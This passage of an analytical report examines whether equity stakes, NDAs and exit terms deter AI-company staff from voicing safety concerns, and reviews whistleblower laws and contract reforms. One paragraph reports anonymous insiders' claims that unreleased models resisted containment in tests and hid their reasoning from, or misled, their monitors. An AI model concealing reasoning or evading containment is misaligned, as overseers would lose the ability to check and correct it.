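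After the laws took effect, the average rating in an industry with typical NDA use fell by 0.16 stars, or about 5 per cent. Reviewers wrote 8 per cent more about the disadvantages of their workplaces but no more about the advantages. They mentioned harassment or bullying 22 per cent more often and were 20 per cent less likely to conceal details such as their job title. The effects were slightly larger in the version published in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports a 6 per cent fall in ratings and a 24 per cent rise in mentions of harassment.

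The 5 per cent figure is partly an extrapolation, because the researchers could not observe an industry without NDAs. Coverage ranged from 41 per cent of workers in construction to 70 per cent in professional and technical services. Their estimate implies that ratings fell by about 0.08 stars more in professional services than in construction. The full effect assumes that ratings would not have changed in an industry with no NDAs. The researchers attribute 20 to 30 per cent of the effects to news coverage of NDAs, which may have emboldened workers who never read the laws.

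This study suggests that a secrecy contract discourages criticism on its own. Workers held back even on an anonymous website, where an employer would have had trouble identifying them. The study didn't involve equity, so it doesn't test any of the four routes.

Later studies examined the effects of the extra speech. *Building Human Capital* cites research by Cheng and colleagues finding that limits on NDAs substantially increased government safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (DeHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster. That fits the idea that managers fix more problems when staff can talk about them.

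The laws may also have had drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) studied more than 80,000 start-ups and found that those covered by laws weakening NDAs in harassment cases hired fewer women and raised less venture capital. They also promoted more women, and more of their male managers left. Chen and colleagues suggest that the start-ups saw a greater legal risk in hiring women. By analogy, an AI company that could no longer stop staff from criticising it might avoid hiring people who seemed likely to criticise it.

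The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) analysed more than 250,000 lawsuits from before and after California restricted secret settlements. The number of cases did not change sharply, and disputes did not become noticeably longer or fiercer, although critics had predicted upheaval in the courts. The analysis covered only litigation, so it does not show whether victims spoke more freely.

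### How far the results carry to AI companies

None of these studies tests the first two routes, the cancellation of vested equity and exclusion from share sales. Most of the fraud research concerns listed companies, whose employees could usually sell vested shares without asking their employer. The best evidence that those threats can work comes from OpenAI's exit documents.

Some evidence supports the fourth route, but it comes from much smaller stakes. The option-rich companies in the watchdog test had average holdings above $6,699 per employee, compared with $44 million at Anthropic when it listed. Staff awards were worth about 15 per cent of Anthropic, compared with about 6 per cent at misreporting companies without a whistleblower. Larger stakes should give people a stronger reason to protect the share price, but nobody has measured whether the effect keeps growing at this scale. For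 example, someone who has already sold $10 million of stock might care less about the next million than an accountant cares about $6,699.

The health-care awards averaged about $47 million, close to the average Anthropic stake, so they offer a rough comparison. If people will spend years in litigation for a chance at that much money, others could plausibly stay quiet to avoid losing it. But a critic at Anthropic would rarely risk her whole stake, since she would keep her vested shares.

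Whether employees speak up depends on the kind of wrongdoing as well as the money. An investigator can establish from the accounts that profits were false, so a fraud whistleblower can expect the evidence to vindicate her eventually. An AI engineer who correctly warns that a launch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster will look wrong 99 times out of 100. She also has less legal reason to speak. Dyck and colleagues found that avoiding legal liability seemed to matter in 35 per cent of the cases with a named whistleblower, but an engineer who says nothing about a lawful launch would rarely face prosecution. Because she has fewer reasons to speak, a smaller financial stake may be enough to keep her quiet.

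Holderness and colleagues linked staff stock options to earnings management carried out through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target, rather than through bookkeeping. Such decisions are often legal. The finding suggests that staff with more equity may help a company chase short-term results, or at least fail to stop it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone objected.

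AI researchers also find new work more easily than most fraud whistleblowers did. The lawyer for one man who exposed fraud at Xerox said his client would never get another job in corporate America. A researcher dismissed by one AI company may have offers from its rivals within weeks, unless her criticism covers the whole industry. Dismissal therefore mostly threatens Ruth's unvested stock, while an accountant with a few thousand dollars in options mostly risks future wages. The 82 per cent figure is a poor guide to what Ruth would lose, even if her employer were just as likely to punish her.

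The NDA results probably apply best to AI companies. The Glassdoor reviews were mostly opinions about employers, as is much criticism of AI companies, and reviewers wrote more negative ones when the legal risk fell. However, the three laws freed them to discuss only unlawful conduct. OpenAI's lifelong ban also covered criticism of lawful conduct, and the company was still asking people to agree to it in 2024, five years after California's law took effect.

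## AI company insiders who spoke out and what they stood to lose

Many AI staff have publicly criticised their companies since 2024, some while holding valuable equity. Anyone who argues that equity silences employees has to account for these critics. The risk they took depended largely on what they said, because an engineer who warns that AI could be dangerous usually risks less than one who accuses her employer of skipping a safety test.

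### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter that Kokotajlo signed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit papers. Five of its 13 signatories still worked at an AI company, and eight had left.

| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | 5 | 2 |
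| Google DeepMind, current staff | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former staff | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, compared with two of the seven former employees. If anonymity had been unrelated to whether someone still worked there, the chance of all four being anonymous would have been about 1 in 22. The only current employee who gave his name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's shares are publicly traded.

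The letter states that some signatories "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", without naming the forms. Current employees could have feared dismissal whether or not they had equity. OpenAI had promised in May not to cancel vested units, but it still controlled when the two anonymous former employees could sell theirs. These two may also have worried about their next job.

The signatories said that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking, they said, and whistleblower law mostly covered illegal acts. The letter did not discuss whether employees'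 own financial stakes might also discourage them from speaking.

It asked the companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets.
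4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first commitment would rule out cancelling a critic's vested equity, and probably barring her from share sales too. None of the four mentions unvested equity, which can be the larger part of an employee's stake. A company that dismissed a critic would breach the spirit of the third, but she would still lose her unvested shares. The fourth is the most demanding because it would protect someone who revealed a company secret. In return, the signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists.

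### General warnings and specific allegations

Suppose Ruth posts that "building AI this fast could end in catastrophe". This is a general warning about the whole industry, and nobody could settle it by looking through her company's files. If she posts that "we launched the last model without the safety test we had promised", that is a specific allegation that an auditor with the test records could confirm or refute.

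Ruth's chief executive can agree with her warning about catastrophe without admitting any wrongdoing, but agreeing with her allegation about the test would mean admitting it. If the missing test was a secret, she has also broken her NDA and told investors something new.

In the earlier example, public criticism with a 25 per cent risk of dismissal had an expected cost to Ruth of $1.7 million. A general warning might carry a 1 per cent risk if her chief executive says much the same thing himself. With $6 million of unvested shares and no effect on the share price, the warning would have an expected cost of $60,000. The 1 per cent is invented, but the difference would be large on any plausible numbers.

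An employee can make specific criticisms that embarrass particular people without using confidential information, for example by attacking a published military contract or a manager's political donation.

### Critics who had left

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company in a lawsuit over its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's plans to restructure were already public. Any of the twelve who still held capped units were arguing against their own financial interest, since the restructuring later removed the caps.

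In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning in very general terms that "the world is in peril."

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that October and announced his departure in an essay for The Atlantic that called the company's culture "broken". He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His main argument, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied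 that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson went further than Sharma by criticising one company and the way it works. But his example in the passages the press quoted was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. Few people would know better than he did whether the 12 reports had left out anything important, and he doesn't say in those passages that they had. There may have been nothing to reveal, or his NDA may have prevented him from revealing it.

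Nobody has reported the size of his stake. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so on a standard four-year schedule about seven-eighths of a grant he received on joining would have vested. He could have sold up to $30 million of stock in the October 2025 sale, if he had that much. His ability to sell any stock he kept still depended on OpenAI's tender offers.

### Campaigns by current researchers

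Current staff have also campaigned openly. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they wanted to show one another where they stood because they believed officials were trying to divide the companies. An employee wondering whether to speak out can also see from such a list how many colleagues the company would have to punish along with her.

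OpenAI staff also won a dispute over political money. The company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal messages about the company's politics. Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to support regulation, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI said that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy.

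These researchers had unusual bargaining power. The most sought-after received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi lists favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post online among their perks. A researcher whose stock vests early loses less by leaving, and a company that has spent so much to hire her will be reluctant to dismiss her. A less prominent engineer may not be able to say the same things safely.

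The largest campaign was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter released in late July 2026 that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by the next day. It asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

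Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Andrew Trask's count of early signatures, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign, though they probably had the largest stakes, and Google's were the least likely, though they could sell vested shares on the stock market. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if equity simply kept employees silent. But Anthropic had recruited many people who were already worried about AI, and its chief executive signed. A fairer test would compare colleagues who joined the same company in the same months but had unvested grants of different sizes.

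Four serving OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter, all anonymously, while 350 signed the 2026 letter. By then OpenAI had grown several times larger, and recent security incidents had made the danger more vivid. The demands also differed. The 2024 signers asked companies to give up power over their staff, whereas the 2026 signers asked the government to prepare for a problem that company leaders said worried them too.

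### How Anthropic answered Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his stock there had vested, and several colleagues publicly agreed with him. His post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "Jacob is correct". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said he thought the company was making a real effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI (getting it to do what people intend). Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

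Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers carry on despite the risk partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He did not say whether these incentives included employees' own shares.

Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior people tend to own more stock, so if he is right, a large stake does not stop people from seeing AI as dangerous. It could still affect whether they believe their own company is the best one to build it. The greater the danger from careless rivals, the more important it seems for Anthropic to stay ahead, which would also help its share price.

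Anthropic's official response was milder. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, a spokesperson said the company was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. This doesn't contradict Hubinger's post, because even the industry's strongest safeguards could be inadequate.

Amodei then partly sided with Coxon, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an essay published the day before, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had said that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the problem but not his remedy. That week NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for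 AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was also urging caution and that OpenAI would delay its listing.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse, and he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His complaint about the safety work at both companies was that it could not withstand this pressure. He did not claim that the work was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

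Axios took the warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That vagueness made it easier for Amodei to agree.

### The unnamed sources of November 2026

Mills's report on staff who doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe to release came closer to specific allegations. It was published on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, when most of the staff's stock was still under lock-up. Her sources described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

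All of these sources were anonymous. They were describing secret test results, so even an employee with no equity would have had good reason to withhold their name. The report also does not identify any model, date or test, perhaps because such details could expose a source. Readers therefore cannot check the claims or tell how many of the sources worked at each company.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of one model's training to do more security work. Both companies accepted the broad concern without confirming the details.

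### The record, person by person

The table leaves out internal complaints that never became public, which are probably the most common kind.

| Who | Position and name | Equity at stake | What they said | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Departed, named | Nearly $2 million, vested | Specific: OpenAI's exit terms. General: lost trust in its leaders | OpenAI backed down on his equity |
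| Other Right to Warn signatories, 2024 | 5 employed, 7 departed; 6 named, 6 anonymous | Unknown | Specific on contracts, general on risk | None known |
| Twelve former OpenAI staff, 2025 | Departed, named | Unknown | Specific, on public plans | None known |
| Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026 | Employed; named in reports | Unknown | Specific: objected internally to a product | Dismissed; OpenAI denies a link |
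| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Departed, named | Unknown | General | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, July 2026 | Employed; many named | Mostly unknown; includes founders with billions | General | Companies endorsed the letter |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Departed, named | No vested Anthropic stock; some OpenAI equity, amount unknown | General | Lost his unvested Anthropic grant |
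| Hubinger, Marks and Benton, September 2026 | Employed, named | Unknown | Mostly general; Hubinger says Anthropic lacks a plan | None known |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, autumn 2026 | Employed when they posted, named | Unknown | General posts; a specific dispute over sharing information | Dismissed; OpenAI denies a link to safety |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Departed, named | Unknown; probably mostly vested | Criticised OpenAI's culture | None known beyond leaving |
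| Sofia Liguori, October 2026 | Departed, named | Unknown | Specific, on public military contracts | None known; Google says it does not enforce its ban on leavers |
| Sources for the November report | Mixed and unclear, anonymous | Unknown | Partly specific, on secret models | None known |

Nobody in the table is known to have lost a job for a general warning alone. OpenAI dismissed four of the people listed, each of whom was involved in a dispute about something specific. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). OpenAI dismissed them only after they were accused of mishandling information.

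Four dismissals are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI gives other reasons for all of them. The campaign against Brockman's donations also shows that staff can openly oppose a specific decision and win. But the donations were public knowledge, so the researchers could oppose them without revealing what a model did in testing.

### Do these warnings show that equity doesn't silence staff?

A large financial stake does not always stop people from criticising the AI industry. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed a warning about AI less than four months before a listing that would make many of them rich. Hubinger and Marks went further ten weeks before the listing.

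Their posts may have put their own money at risk. Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. If a pause would halve Anthropic's share price, a post that raised the chance of one by one percentage point would cost a researcher with the company's average stake of $44 million an expected $220,000. Hubinger's actual holdings are not public, and one post probably changes the odds by much less than a percentage point. Still, researchers who cared only about their shares would have had no reason to support Coxon.

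The record better fits a more careful theory, that equity does little to discourage warnings that management shares but may discourage allegations that management would dispute. Investors had little to learn from the general warnings, since Anthropic itself stated in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. In November the company went public at about $1.5 trillion, compared with the $1.2 trillion implied by private trades in July, before most people had heard of Coxon. His warning did not ruin the listing, though the price might have been higher without it.

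ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the two companies stand to gain from their warnings. If the warnings are partly advertising, as sceptics suspect, equity gives staff a reason to join in. Staff warnings would then tell us even less about whether their equity would stop them from reporting a failed test.

The strongest evidence against the careful theory would be a public accusation, by a current employee with a lot of unvested stock, that management was hiding a specific danger. Nobody in the table made one. But equity is only one possible reason, since an NDA and the fear of dismissal would also deter such an employee, who may also have nothing to report.

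Coxon's case somewhat supports that last possibility. He had no Anthropic stock left to protect and was willing to accuse the company of gambling with people's lives, yet he said he had not seen it compromise safety. However, he had worked there for only four months, training models rather than testing their safety, so he probably missed a good deal.

The table also cannot show how many people decided to say nothing. Suppose 50 engineers at a company know that a model failed a test. Forty would speak if they had no equity, but because of their stock only two do. The stock has silenced 38 people, but outsiders see only two employees criticising a company that has made them rich, and might reasonably conclude that money doesn't silence anyone. The public record would look the same if only two of the 50 had ever been willing to speak, with or without stock.

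It is similarly unclear why roughly 5,000 Anthropic employees had not signed *Pacing the Frontier* when Trask counted. Some must have disagreed with it or never read it, and others may have been waiting for their shares to vest.

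## Laws and contract changes that lower the cost of speaking

When OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024, no US whistleblower law protected an engineer who warned the public about a dangerous but lawful AI model. Several laws did protect reports to officials, and OpenAI's agreements may well have broken one of those laws.

### What US law already protected

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling its staff about a possible breach of securities law (Rule 21F-17, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can break the rule even if its contract did not stop anyone from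 reporting.

In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, although KBR had agreed to change the wording and contact staff who had signed it. According to Fortune (2023), the rule also covers contracts that make departing staff give up whistleblower awards. These awards can reach 30 per cent of the fines the SEC collects.

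In July 2024 ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. Their lawyers listed four faults in the company's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
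- The agreements were themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up whistleblower awards.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up the complaint in a letter to Sam Altman on 1 August, worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees". More than two years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. It investigates in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the complaint or is still investigating. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule, though National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) cites a New York federal court that rejected this argument.

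Strict enforcement would still have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to discuss AI risk in public. The rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. Suppose Ruth learns that her company skipped a safety test. She could report a possible fraud if the company had told investors that it tested every model, but the rule would not help her if it had told them nothing about testing.

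When Anthropic went public, its employees gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for reporting shareholder fraud, which could include a false safety claim in a prospectus.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* explains that the complaint also relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected legal violation. A company therefore cannot use trade secrecy to stop staff from reporting lawbreaking to the government.

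California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of lawbreaking made to a public body or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. Under federal labour law, the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers could not offer severance agreements that broadly forbid criticism, but the ruling did not protect supervisors.

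### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It protects some of their employees when they report a danger that doesn't involve illegal conduct.

These "covered employees" are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read this definition to include everyone in information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An engineer may learn which reading is right only after she has been fired and sued. The San Francisco Public Press objects in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final wording left out thousands of junior staff, as well as freelancers and board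 members.

The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must come from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This part of the law does not protect an engineer who expects 40 deaths, or one who expects a person to direct the model in a cyberattack, however large.

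The law is more useful for specific allegations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee, covered or not, may report a breach of these duties under section 1102.5. If Ruth's company had promised a test in its framework and then skipped it, she could tell the state's attorney general.

The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lists who may receive an employee's report of catastrophic danger: the attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups such as METR are not on the list.

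Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If she did not, she could lose her job if the company works out who she is.

An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This would help with the problem in Ryan Beiermeister's dispute with OpenAI, where most of the evidence about motive is in the company's files.

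Lawyers disagree about what a company can owe for retaliating against a whistleblower under California's SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that staff may claim damages for any harm and that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI applies the $1 million limit only to the law's other duties, and puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000. The lower figure is probably right, because the whistleblower section is in the Labor Code and sets no penalty of its own. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory damages. The law provides for legal fees and court orders, leaves other state remedies available, and doesn't mention employee equity.

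The court orders could be worth more to Ruth than the fines. A judge can grant a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. If the order kept Ruth in her job, her shares would presumably keep vesting. In the earlier example, she has 6,000 unvested shares at $1,000 each, and $2.4 million of stock would vest during the first year of the case.

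### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They could report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, even if they did not expect it to cause 50 deaths. The protection would cover reports to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a manager with authority to act, but not to the press.

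The bill refers to a company's failure to respond appropriately to the danger, and this phrase could weaken the protection for reports of danger. If Ruth's company held two meetings about the skipped test and then launched anyway, it could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and they want Congress to delete the phrase.

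An employee who wins would get her job back, compensation, and twice her lost pay with interest. For AI staff, the size of the award depends heavily on whether lost pay includes stock. Suppose Ruth earns $400,000 a year and has 6,000 unvested shares when her company fires her, and she wins two years later. By then 4,200 of the shares would have vested, worth $4.2 million if the share price had not changed. Her doubled pay would be $1.6 million if only salary counts and $10 million if stock counts too.

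Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let her recover cancelled vested equity, but they call the case law on unvested equity "thin and contested". For instance, the court in *Shah v. Skillz* held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, partly because a $600,000 payout is small for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock pay.

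Doubling the award helps make up for the chance that a whistleblower loses her case. If Ruth had an even chance of winning, an award equal to her loss would cover half of it on average, and a double award would cover all of it, not counting legal costs and the years of waiting.

The bill also prevents a company from using an NDA against someone who has made a protected report, but this doesn't help an employee who believes the NDA and so never reports. Thomas Le Bonniec, who worked for an Apple subcontractor and had privacy concerns about Apple's voice assistant, told Fortune that his contract's threat of "monetary damages" was "scary". Gitau and colleagues therefore propose banning contracts that discourage reporting, modelled on Rule 21F-17. They would also protect the immigration status of staff on work visas as soon as they filed a complaint.

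The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the last action as the bill's referral to a Senate committee more than a year earlier. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A broader House draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on AI whistleblowers.

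Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Congress was still working on the defence bill in mid-November and that it was unclear whether the final text would include the amendment. If Congress does not pass the protections before its session ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects are uncertain. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

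### Europe and Britain

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, shareholders and relatives as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so reporting a skipped safety test might be protected. The EU's AI Office runs a reporting channel for AI insiders. But most staff of the leading American companies work outside the EU, as do Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

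British law already voids contract terms that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern a danger to health or safety even if no law has been broken, and a worker can make it publicly if strict conditions are met.

In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak about it to anyone, even if they have signed an NDA. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) relays the Guardian's account. The proposal as he described it doesn't cover warnings about AI. A DeepMind researcher could say that her manager harassed her, but would gain no new right to say that the company neglects safety.

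Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive at Facebook (now Meta), welcomed the plan and asked him to protect AI insiders too. She signed a severance agreement when she left, and Meta has obtained an interim arbitration ruling that prevents her from discussing her memoir. In 2026, on legal advice, she sat silently on stage at a literary festival. Meta says the book contains false claims. Her case shows how well a ban on criticism can work when a company enforces it, even if the employee has already published.

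### How far the laws reach the four routes

| | Cancelled vested equity | Exclusion from share sales | Lost unvested equity | Speech to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Bars threats that impede a report to the SEC | Bars threats that impede a report to the SEC | No remedy | No |
| California law, including SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A court order might keep her employed and vesting | No |
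| Federal bill, not yet law | Probably recoverable | Not mentioned | Unsettled | No |
| EU directive | Full compensation under national law | Full compensation under national law | Full compensation under national law | Yes, on conditions |
| UK proposal on NDAs | No | No | No | Only about crime or harassment |

Exclusion from a share sale is the hardest loss to remedy. The federal bill forbids employers to discriminate against a whistleblower "in any other manner", which might cover such exclusion. But courts usually award what a person has lost, and if the share price rose after the sale, the whistleblower may have lost nothing on paper, even though she may have needed the money to pay a lawyer or support herself. An order to let her into the next sale would help her more than damages.

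None of these laws removes an employee's interest in the share price. An SEC award could offset that interest, but only if she reports a securities violation that leads to a large enough penalty. The federal bill offers no award.

The laws also give little protection to most of the critics described so far, who spoke publicly about conduct that was probably legal. Protecting all such speech by statute would be difficult because a court would have to decide which warnings were reasonable. A company can protect such speech more easily by giving up its power to punish it.

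### Changing the contracts

In the earlier example, Ruth faced an expected cost of $2.9 million if she criticised her company publicly and stayed, with a 25 per cent risk of dismissal and a 30 per cent risk of forfeiture. The table shows how four changes to her contract would affect that figure, if the company applies continued vesting to public criticism as well as to official reports.

| Change | Ruth's expected cost |
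|---|---|
| None | $2.9m |
| No forfeiture for speech | $1.7m |
| Equal access to share sales | $2.8m |
| Yearly grants that vest within a year | $2.0m |
| A year of continued vesting after dismissal | $2.3m |
| All four | under $0.1m |

Of these changes, a ban on forfeiture for speech saves the employee the most money, and it does little harm to an honest company. The company's best objection is that the threat of forfeiture protects trade secrets. A lawsuit may come too late if an engineer takes a model's design to a competitor, but the threat of losing millions in stock could stop her from taking it. The contract could address this by allowing forfeiture only after a court finds that she stole secrets, so that the company could not decide on its own that an embarrassing post was a leak. The promise not to take equity for speech also needs to be in the equity contract, with no amendment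 unless the holder agrees, so that later management cannot withdraw it.

Equal access to sales would cost the company no money, but current staff could sell less whenever buyers were scarce. In OpenAI's sale of December 2024, buyers were willing to take four-fifths of the eligible stock. If everyone had wanted to sell everything, an equal rule would have let each person sell 80 per cent. Anyone with $10 million of stock could have sold $8 million, whereas OpenAI guaranteed a former employee with that much only $2 million. Companies can argue that giving current staff priority helps to keep them. That is a fair reason to reward people for staying, but it doesn't justify a power to exclude one former employee by name, which a company could give up while keeping the priority.

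Companies will resist shorter vesting more strongly, because four-year grants are one of their main ways of keeping researchers. Shorter grants could also hurt employees who criticize the company. If Ruth receives 2,400 shares every January and they all vest by December, she never has more than a year's stock to lose. But her manager decides every year how much stock to grant her, and can give her nothing the next January without firing her. With a four-year grant, the company has already promised most of her stock for the next few years. Shorter vesting therefore protects her only if the company also fixes the size of later grants in advance or lets someone other than her manager set them.

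Continued vesting would let a dismissed whistleblower keep receiving shares for a time, as if she still worked there. It would also give employees a reason to file reports in bad faith. Suppose an engineer with as many unvested shares as Ruth is about to be dismissed for poor work. By filing a safety report first, he could gain $2.4 million from a year of continued vesting. The contract could require that he reported before learning of the dismissal and had reasonable grounds, with an independent arbitrator deciding both. Even then, some opportunists would qualify and some honest employees would not.

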